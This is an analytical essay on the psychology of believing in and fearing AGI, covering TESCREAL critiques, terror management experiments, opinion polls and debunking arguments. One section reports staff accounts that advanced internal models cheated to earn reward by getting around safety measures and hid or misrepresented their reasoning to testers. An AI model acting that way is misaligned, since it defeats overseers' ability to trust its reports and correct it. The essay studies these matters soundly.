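| Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology | Biology |
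| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | Error |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible | None directly |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future matter enormously | None directly |

In Truthdig, Torres argues that transhumanism began when some twentieth-century atheists found that their lives lacked the meaning and hope that religion had provided. In Torres's account, they invented a secular religion in which people would build heaven themselves. Freezing the dead for future doctors to revive replaced resurrection, and AGI would be the God. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but thinks the profit motive is only part of the explanation.

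Gebru and Torres also trace these ideas to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that the movement's prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. One historical link is Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

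Torres's best evidence that the movements influenced AI companies is about particular people. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded two organisations that study or campaign about risks to humanity's survival, and Altman has made plans to preserve his own brain. This shows that some of the people who started and funded the companies hoped to escape human limits, but not that this hope led thousands of employees to join, or that nobody would have built such systems without it.

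In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Republicans and Democrats disagree about much, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in voting. Similarly, people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up may both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist.

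In its summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Globaia answers part of this objection by noting that not everyone in these movements believes everything on the list, and that the paper is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. But Brennan was mainly criticising Torres's popular writing, which is less careful. For instance, Torres claims in a 2026 article that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley agrees that the future belongs to digital beings. Amodei is a counterexample, because he deliberately avoids talk of uploaded minds, which he thinks carries unstated assumptions about what future is desirable.

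Brennan also responds to the charge that these communities are religious. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that. If working together for a better world makes a community religious, then many charities and political parties are religious too. The theme of escaping death fits effective altruism and longtermism especially poorly, because they are mainly views about how to help others and do not promise their followers longer lives.

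Some months before Heaven's article appeared, James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh made the opposite comparison. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which they discussed on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they argued that the critics think like conspiracy theorists when they blame a small elite for a complex set of ideas. They want a left-wing vision of the future that keeps the hope of liberation and corrects the faults of the TESCREAL philosophies. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* adds that the critics' own language about false paradises comes from twentieth-century Christian debates. Each side can find religious or conspiratorial patterns in the other, which suggests that such patterns are too common to identify what is distinctive about believing in AGI.

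### Becker's theory and how psychologists made it testable

The psychological version of the argument goes back to *The Denial of Death* (1973) by the anthropologist Ernest Becker. He thought people fear death, especially a death that makes their lives meaningless. Cultures ease this fear by offering what he called hero systems, which are ways to earn a sense of lasting value. Religions may offer literal immortality in an afterlife. Other hero systems offer symbolic immortality through something that outlasts a person, such as a skyscraper, a scientific discovery or a family.

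AGI could offer hope of both literal and symbolic immortality. Uploading a mind would be a form of literal immortality, while an engineer who expects to die might still value having helped create the most important machine in history. But Bornschein (2011), in *Welcome To the Machine*, an essay for a website devoted to Becker's work, wonders whether anxiety about death is what will distinguish people from their "immortal creations".

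Becker's theory covers almost everything people do, because he held that even a scientific society is religious in this broad sense. It would apply equally to someone who devoted their life to stopping AGI, or to writing books against it. So by itself it doesn't explain why a person chooses AGI instead of medicine, politics or having children.

From the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed Becker's ideas into terror management theory, which makes predictions that experiments can test. It works as follows:

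1. People want to live but know that they will die, and this knowledge could cause them constant terror.
2. A cultural worldview, meaning a shared set of beliefs and values, reduces the terror by giving life meaning and offering literal or symbolic immortality.
3. Self-esteem gives people the sense that they are living up to the worldview and so deserve its protection.
4. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend their worldview more strongly.
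5. Attacking their worldview should bring thoughts of death closer to mind, and affirming it should push those thoughts away.

Experimenters usually test the fourth step by asking some participants to write about their own death, a condition called mortality salience, while others write about something unpleasant or neutral. Both groups then do a short unrelated task, because the theory predicts that people first push away thoughts of death and defend their worldview only once they have stopped consciously thinking about death.

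### Experiments on death and secular belief

Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013) tested in *Scientific faith* whether belief in science increases under threat, as religious belief sometimes does. They measured belief in science by asking people to rate ten statements from 1 to 6, such as "All the tasks human beings face are soluble by science." The most hopeful advocates of AGI make a similar claim about it.

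In their first study, Farias and colleagues compared 52 rowers about to race with 48 who were training. The racers reported more stress, and their average belief in science was 4.03, compared with 3.54 for the others. But the researchers did not assign rowers to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also mention that rowers about to compete may have been thinking about the science behind their training or equipment.

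The second study randomly assigned 60 staff and students at two British universities to write about either their own death or dental pain. After they completed a mood questionnaire, belief in science averaged 3.94 in the death group and 3.41 in the dental pain group. If thinking about death had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 0.07 to 0.99 points.

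The researchers also measured belief that genes and upbringing determine how people behave. This belief rose by 0.25 points, which was not statistically significant. They took this as support for their prediction that people find comfort in science as a method rather than in particular scientific claims. But they did not report a test of whether the two increases differed, and a joint test of both measures just missed the usual threshold for significance.

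Farias and colleagues also point out that they tested only one direction, so their experiments do not show that believing in science makes anyone less afraid. They distinguish belief in science from belief in progress, because someone can trust science completely and still expect a terrible future. Many people who fear AGI fit that description.

Other researchers have studied beliefs closer to the hope for AGI. Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues reported in 2009 that reminders of death made people defend the idea of human progress more strongly. In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published several studies of public attitudes to mind uploading. People who were more anxious about death tended to approve of it more, and people who were easily disgusted tended to condemn it. Familiarity with science fiction also strongly predicted approval. The link with death anxiety was a correlation, so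 it doesn't show that the anxiety caused the approval.

In experiments, religious participants generally report stronger belief after thinking about death, but the results for non-religious participants are mixed. In some experiments they became firmer in their disbelief, while in another atheists did not change and agnostics became more religious. If reminders of death simply strengthened whatever worldview people already had, the atheists in that experiment should have become more convinced of their atheism.

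Many Labs 4, a much larger project published in 2022, cast doubt on the basic effect. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had written about death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, and others designed their own version. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, after exclusions, the effect did not appear with either approach.

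Supporters of terror management theory criticised an early draft of Many Labs 4 for including laboratories with fewer participants than its own plan required, and said that an effect appeared when they applied the plan's rule. They could also argue that praise for the United States no longer comforts young Americans as it did in 1994. Nearly 300 published studies report results in favour of the theory, but they are weaker evidence if journals were more likely to publish positive results. Many Labs 4 did not test belief in science, but it weakens the case that Farias and colleagues' second study found a real effect, because that study used the same kind of writing task with about one twenty-fifth as many people.

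### Which links researchers have tested

The idea that fear of death explains the pursuit of AGI depends on several claims, and the evidence is weaker for the claims more closely related to AGI.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reminders of death make people defend their worldview | Many published experiments in favour, but a large replication found no effect |
| Reminders of death increase belief in science | One experiment by Farias and colleagues with 60 people |
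| Believing in science reduces fear of death | Not tested by Farias and colleagues |
| People who fear death more are more favourable to mind uploading | A correlation among members of the public |
| Fear of death motivates people who build or fund AGI | Not tested in any of these studies |

None of these studies measured death anxiety among people who build or back AGI. Altman's interest in preserving his brain is evidence about one influential person, and he could want a longer life because he enjoys living, not because he is terrified of dying. Whether terror of dying would count against his belief in AGI is a separate question.

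A survey of AI researchers' fear of death would be hard to interpret. Believers in AGI might be more afraid than others if fear led them to the belief, or less afraid if the belief comforted them. Research on religion has the same problem. Donovan reviewed 137 studies and found that people who were more religious feared death less in over half of the studies and more in about a tenth, with no clear difference in the rest.

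An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign AI engineers to write about either their own death or dental pain, then ask all of them when they expect AGI and how much good they think it will do. Questions about progress in unrelated fields, such as battery design, would help show whether any effect was specific to AGI. The experiment would need hundreds of engineers, since Many Labs 4 suggests any effect is likely to be small.

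## What people fear about AGI and what moves that fear

Cave and Dihal found a fear to match each hope for intelligent machines, but by late 2026 far more Americans reported concern about AI than excitement. Pollsters rarely asked about AGI, so most of the evidence is about AI in general.

### What Americans told pollsters

A Quinnipiac University poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked instead about the pace of AI development. In its poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow,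 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 27 per cent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five surveys by different organisations. Roser used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for may be badly biased. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. The table includes three of these surveys and the two polls above.

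| Poll | Who answered, and when in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | US adults, results released 30 September | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% the reverse |
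| Ipsos | 2,545 US adults, 9–13 October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 US adults, 19–23 March | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% more harm, 34% more good |

Poll results on AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose, and only 9 per cent were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between harm and good, 34 per cent expected more good. So Pew's 9 per cent is not a measure of how many Americans expect AI to be useful.

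Roser takes the 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading if "could" covers very small risks. Someone might reasonably be somewhat concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that came closer to asking about probability, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

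### Loss of control, misuse and jobs

People who worry about AI may be thinking of different dangers. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Misuse doesn't require AGI, because a criminal can do damage with a system that is good at only one thing.

Fear of losing control of AI is still widespread. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. So someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could be worried about control, workers, or both.

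None of the questions in the table mentions AGI. Answers to a question about AGI would be hard to interpret, because each respondent could define it differently. Superintelligence is a little easier to explain, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building it. But people can oppose superintelligence without fearing extinction, for instance because they expect it to make a few companies too powerful.

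### Opinion in other countries

The best comparison across countries is the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem.

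Trippenbach and colleagues also compare polls about work. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a European Union survey, over 60 per cent of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively, although 84 per cent wanted the technology to be carefully managed. The questions differ too much to compare the results directly, but Trippenbach and colleagues point out that European workers generally have stronger legal protection, which might make the same technology less frightening.

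### Fear as a judgement about coping

Appraisal theory, from psychology, would explain such a difference. It holds that emotions depend on how people judge a situation, and that they feel fear when they see a threat to something they care about and doubt that they can cope with it. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) illustrates how much circumstances matter with a tiger, which is far more frightening in the wild than in a zoo, where a cage removes most of the danger.

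A related theory, Kim Witte's Extended Parallel Process Model, predicts that people who see a serious threat will accept a warning and act on it if they think they can do something about the threat, but will become afraid and try to avoid the subject if they feel helpless. Kieslich and colleagues note that experiments have not clearly confirmed the whole model, but that researchers agree a warning's persuasiveness depends on both how serious people think the threat is and whether they think they can do something about it.

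The theory suggests why AGI might be harder to face than other dangers from AI. A worker can learn new skills and a parent can take away a child's phone, but hardly anyone can do much alone about a machine that escapes human control.

Kieslich and colleagues asked 891 Germans how threatening they found AI that recognises patterns, predicts, recommends or decides in medicine, hiring and lending. Respondents found AI in medicine less threatening overall than AI that screened job or loan applicants. They saw little threat in a medical system that detected an illness or recommended a treatment, but more in one that chose the treatment by itself. Fear of AI therefore depends partly on how much people let it decide, which Kapoor and Narayanan call power as opposed to capability.

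### Measuring AI anxiety

Earlier researchers measured fear of AI less precisely. Liang and Lee used four questions from a general survey of American fears and concluded that about a quarter of Americans had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. Kieslich and colleagues object that two of the questions were about robots and two about AI, and that only one was about jobs. Combining robots and AI matters because a quarter of people in a British survey confused the two.

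The main specialised questionnaire is now the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, on which people rate statements from 1 to 7. According to the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), the scale covers four topics: learning to use AI, losing one's job, depending on AI too much, and machines that resemble humans. Extinction is not one of them, so someone terrified of AGI could get a moderate score. A person could also score high without having thought about AGI.

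Jo proposes a broader division into five kinds of anxiety:

- being unable to keep up with the technology
- losing one's job or role
- distrusting AI systems and losing control to them
- no longer knowing what separates humans from machines
- expecting a catastrophe for humanity

These can feed one another. For example, a person who distrusts the system that rejected their loan application may come to fear for society. Jo considers AI anxiety a response to stress that can make existing problems worse, not a psychiatric disorder. The evidence for even this modest claim is limited. In one study of 217 Romanian adults, stress about AI accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in anxiety. But the researchers measured both at the same time, so general anxiety might have caused the stress about AI rather than the reverse.

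The most alarming figures come from a survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that, in connection with AI, 96 per cent feared death and 93 per cent felt anxious about meaninglessness. They warned of a potential "psychological pandemic".

The study does not support that warning. Alkhalifah and colleagues took a general questionnaire about existential anxiety and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. One of the resulting items is about whether people, in terms of AI, often think about death and feel anxious about it. Nobody answered the original version for comparison, so the study can't separate anxiety about AI from anxiety people already had.

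Almost half of the participants, 143 people, had not heard of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT, yet they were about as anxious as those who had tried it. The two groups' average scores were 8.62 and 8.65 out of 13. If AI had caused the anxiety, the people who had not heard of its recent progress should have been calmer.

The percentages are also inflated. For the two statements about emptiness, 52 and 57 per cent of participants gave the anxious answer. Alkhalifah and colleagues reported emptiness in 79 per cent, which they could reach only by counting people who gave the anxious answer to just one statement. They also recruited through social media, and half of the participants were in their twenties, so the sample does not represent the Saudi public.

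### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Critics say that people who warn of extinction draw attention away from the damage AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and argued for serious discussion of actual risks instead. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings divert people's attention.

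Three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, included 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject matter. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter. The third used all three ratings.

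As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the headlines should also have lowered concern about present harms. The next table gives their effect on that concern, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
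|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these changes, the rise of 0.18, was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 points, the only sign of distraction, just missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

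This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend it on biased hiring software, even if every member still cares about both. Hoes and Gilardi also tested the effect of reading a few headlines once, not of years of exposure.

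### Which warnings make people want to act

Raising concern is different from getting people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages for each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

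They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. On average, each person saw each message a little over three times. Because people had to choose between messages, they couldn't rate them all highly.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth.

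Because the scores are relative, warnings of extinction could still motivate some people despite ranking last, though less than warnings about jobs do. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single sentence about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. The participants reported what they thought would move them, which may differ from what they would do.

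The researchers want the public to demand regulation of AI, so they are not neutral. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They are worried about extinction themselves, which makes its poor score more believable. However, the Seismic Foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its June survey.

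Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. One is that people push away reminders of death, as terror management theory holds, though the researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

Witte's model offers another explanation. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made a catastrophe seem more possible, but gave readers no reason to think they could prevent it. If helplessness is the obstacle, a warning of extinction should work better when it includes something useful that readers can do. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether people felt able to cope, so their results cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

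### Fear among the people who build the systems

Some of the strongest fear is inside the AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people who knew of the internal debates, said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

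The employees had specific reasons. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, even if that means getting around safety measures. Researchers check models by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

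Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated keeping the best models for internal use. Several employees feared their own executives' judgement and expected them to put profits before safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither answer contradicts the employees' account of the tests.

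Mills does not say what share of the staff is afraid, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would be better evidence, but the report is still informative about the kind of fear involved. According to Mills, the internal models had not yet far surpassed humans in virtually every field, so these employees became afraid before AGI or superintelligence arrived. They saw a growing threat and doubted they could control it, the combination that appraisal theory associates with fear.

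### Knowledge, fiction and events

It is unclear whether fear of AI comes from ignorance. Jo cites a study in which people who understood AI better were less anxious about it, and recommends education as part of treatment. Alkhalifah and colleagues similarly suggest that frequent use reduces anxiety, but only two of their participants used AI every day.

Many of the employees in Mills's report are afraid of AI, though they know far more about it than the public does. Hoes and Gilardi also mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent. Knowledge may reduce some fears and increase others. Someone who learns to use a chatbot has less reason to fear being left behind, but an engineer who learns that a model has deceived its testers has more reason to fear losing control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before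 and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that there is little research on how people with different amounts of prior knowledge change their minds when they hear the arguments about extinction.

Fiction is another possible source of fear. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that films and novels had polarised opinion and distracted people from what the technology could actually do. Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *The Terminator* make a machine takeover easy to imagine but also easy to dismiss as entertainment. These are informed opinions that don't measure fiction's effect. Laakasuo's studies of mind uploading showed that people who like science fiction aren't always hostile to technology. *The Terminator* also came out in 1984, so it can't easily explain why opinion has changed since 2021.

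Events fit the timing better. Trippenbach and colleagues found little interest in "AI extinction" in Google searches from 2021 to 2025, even around the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

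In September 2026 the danger of losing control of AI was in the news, with reports of rogue AI agents and warnings from people in the industry. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern in Britain after a week of such warnings. It is hard to separate the effect of what AI systems did from the effect of what prominent people said about it. Concern did not rise on every question. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September.

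Liberals and conservatives also responded differently to the same events. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov uses a volunteer panel, so its exact percentages are less reliable than those of the polls Roser chose, but AP-NORC found a similar division. In its poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

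Democrats and Republicans had lived through the same advances and could have seen the same films, so political loyalty probably explains part of the difference in how much they worry. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Republicans who trust him may worry less for that reason, and Democrats may worry more because he is in charge. But the parties differ much less about what the government should do. Labow reports that similar shares of each want it to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

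## Whether the motive behind a belief counts against it

Believers in AGI and sceptics accuse each other of denial. Sceptics say that believers can't accept being limited and mortal, and believers say that sceptics can't accept that a machine might match them. Either charge could be true of many people without settling whether anyone can build AGI. Motives are sometimes relevant, though, and it is hard to say when.

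### When a cause undermines a belief

Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some cause, such as a wish or a fear, explains why people hold a belief.
2. The cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The belief is therefore unjustified.

A debunking argument can show that a belief is unjustified, but not that it is false. Suppose someone reads the time from a clock that stopped yesterday at ten past four. The clock would show ten past four at any hour, so it gives the person no good reason to believe it is ten past four. The belief could still be true, because a stopped clock is right twice a day. If the person has also looked at a working watch, the belief is justified after all.

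So the argument succeeds only if the cause influences the people concerned and they have no independent evidence for their belief. Someone who ignores these conditions and judges a claim by its origin commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when he pictured a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, even though dreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories.

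Motives matter most when people have to rely on someone's word. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company has built AGI, and its chief executive then announces that it has. If the executive was 90 per cent likely to say so if it was true and 10 per cent likely if it was false, the investor should raise the estimate to 79 per cent. If the executive was 90 per cent likely to say so either way, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. A strong motive can make the announcement useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before. Evidence that outsiders can check for themselves, such as a proof written in Lean, is equally strong whatever the company's motive.

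### The charge against sceptics

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing replied to nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so people should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing thought that people seldom said this openly but that it affected most who considered the subject. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more likely to base their belief in human superiority on it.

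Turing didn't think this objection needed refuting, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. He was right that there was nothing to refute, since the fact that an outcome would be dreadful is no evidence that it won't happen. But he didn't treat the motive he suspected as a reply to every opponent. He answered the other objections on their merits, including one based on mathematical limits to what machines can prove.

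Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, are less consistent about motive. They say at the start that they want to reveal the critics' motivations, but later that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They write about doubts that AI is dangerous, not doubts that AGI is possible, and classify these doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They separate denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from sceptics, who accept some danger but question how great it is.

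The later statement is the better policy. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy define a "denialist" by what the person concludes, and someone could reach that conclusion by honest reasoning. Their best replies don't depend on motives. For example, some sceptics say that superintelligence is too distant to worry about, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that developing good safety methods might take even longer.

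In five studies with 5,111 participants in total, the psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) tested how people react to progress in AI. They first identified which human attributes people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and which they think only humans have, such as a personality or beliefs. According to Stanford's business school, participants rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctively human ones.

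For the main test, Santoro and Monin divided about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups then rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive traits, such as personality, morality and relationships. They call this the AI Effect.

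We would expect this result if people protect their sense of being special by valuing whatever machines still lack. But even someone who isn't defensive has a good reason to stop thinking of logic as what sets humans apart after learning that machines can use it. If participants took "essential to being human" to mean "what makes humans different", they were right to change their ratings.

Participants also weren't rating what machines will be able to do. Someone could consider morality essential to being human and still expect machines to acquire it. An average change among people who have just read an article doesn't show why a particular computer scientist doubts that AGI is possible. The effect may not last, either. A blog post from SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, raises the question of whether people who now use AI routinely still feel threatened by its progress.

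### The charge against believers

Goldfeder and colleagues say people treat human intelligence as general because it flatters them and because they find it hard to imagine their own limits. They don't commit the genetic fallacy, because they first use examples such as chess to argue that human intelligence is specialised, and only then use these causes to explain why so many people get it wrong. But they offer no evidence that self-flattery influenced anyone who wrote a definition of AGI.

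Goldfeder and colleagues' point about blind spots is a better debunking argument. If people would feel general whether or not they were, the feeling is not evidence that they are. But Hassabis has independent evidence, because the inventions he lists work regardless of how their makers felt about their own minds.

Self-flattery could also lead to opposite beliefs. Someone proud of human reason might conclude that no machine could equal it, as Turing suspected intellectuals of doing. Someone else with the same pride might conclude that humans are clever enough to build such a machine. If pride would explain either belief equally well, it can't help anyone choose between them.

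The charge that people believe in AGI to escape the fear of death has a weaker basis. The experiments on that fear did not test the people who build or fund AGI, so the claim that it motivates them is a guess. Even if that claim were shown to be true, believers could still support their view by pointing to what AI systems have done.

### The same arguments about size

One way to test an argument is to keep its form and change its subject. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) do this in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody dated 1 April in which they pretend to prove that no machine will ever be larger than a human. Each of their seven arguments resembles one that people make about AI.

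| Argument about size | Similar argument about AI |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands how the human body grows, so nobody can build anything larger. | Nobody can model the brain, so nobody can build AGI. |
| "Human-level largeness" could mean height, weight or volume, so it is meaningless. | Intelligence has no single measure, so "human-level" AI is meaningless. |
| People can stand on chairs or wear thick sweaters, so they can be any size and nothing can be larger. | People can understand anything, so no machine could understand more. |
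| Evolution taught people to fear larger beings, so the belief in supersized machines is false. | Fear or hope explains the belief in AGI, so it is false. |
| A machine and a human together are always larger than the machine alone. | People working with AI will always do better than AI alone. |
| A machine can't be "larger than life", so it can never truly be large. | A machine can't be conscious, so it can never truly be intelligent. |
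| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rule it out. | Gödel's theorem proves that minds can do things no machine can. |

Lorries and ships exist, so every argument in the left-hand column must contain a mistake. An argument about AI with exactly the same form can't establish its conclusion by that form alone. It needs another premise that is specific to intelligence.

The psychological argument fails most clearly. Its premise may well be true, because our ancestors would have benefited from being wary of anyone much bigger than themselves, but that has no bearing on how large a machine can be. Garfinkel and colleagues also make fun of the charge that the belief comes from hope. They suggest that people imagine supersized machines as perfected versions of themselves, and urge readers to "stop daydreaming about something larger than ourselves". Like Epstein's call to accept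 human limits, that may be good advice, but following it would teach people nothing about what machines can do.

Three of the parody's nine authors worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, so they had a professional interest in people taking advanced AI seriously. Anyone who dismissed the parody because of that interest would be rejecting a belief for the motive behind it, which is the mistake the parody describes.

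### How size differs from intelligence

The most important difference is that everybody has seen things larger than a human, but nobody has seen anything that outdoes humans at every mental task. Readers therefore know that the conclusion about size is false before they find the error in the argument, which they don't know about the conclusion that AGI is impossible. So the parody can discredit some reasons for thinking AGI impossible without providing any reason to think it possible.

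Size, like intelligence, is easier to compare when one thing exceeds another on every measure. A blue whale is longer, heavier and bulkier than a person, so the choice of measure makes no difference. A lamp post is taller than a person but much thinner, so whether it is larger depends on the measure. Garfinkel and colleagues mention lamp posts in a footnote as systems that exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". AI systems have been more like lamp posts than whales, as GPT-5's uneven scores showed. The objection that intelligence has no single measure is therefore reasonable when someone calls an uneven system "human-level", but it would not apply to a machine that did better than people at everything.

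Engineers can make a machine larger by adding more metal, without searching for the right arrangement. Building an intelligent machine requires finding a program that works, and van Rooij and colleagues argue that this search is intractable. Nothing in the parody corresponds to their theorem, so their argument needs a separate reply like Guerzhoy's. The parody's argument about growth applies better to Landgrebe and Smith, who think nobody can build AGI without a model of the brain. They can answer that intelligence, unlike size, requires such a model, but then they have to defend that premise.

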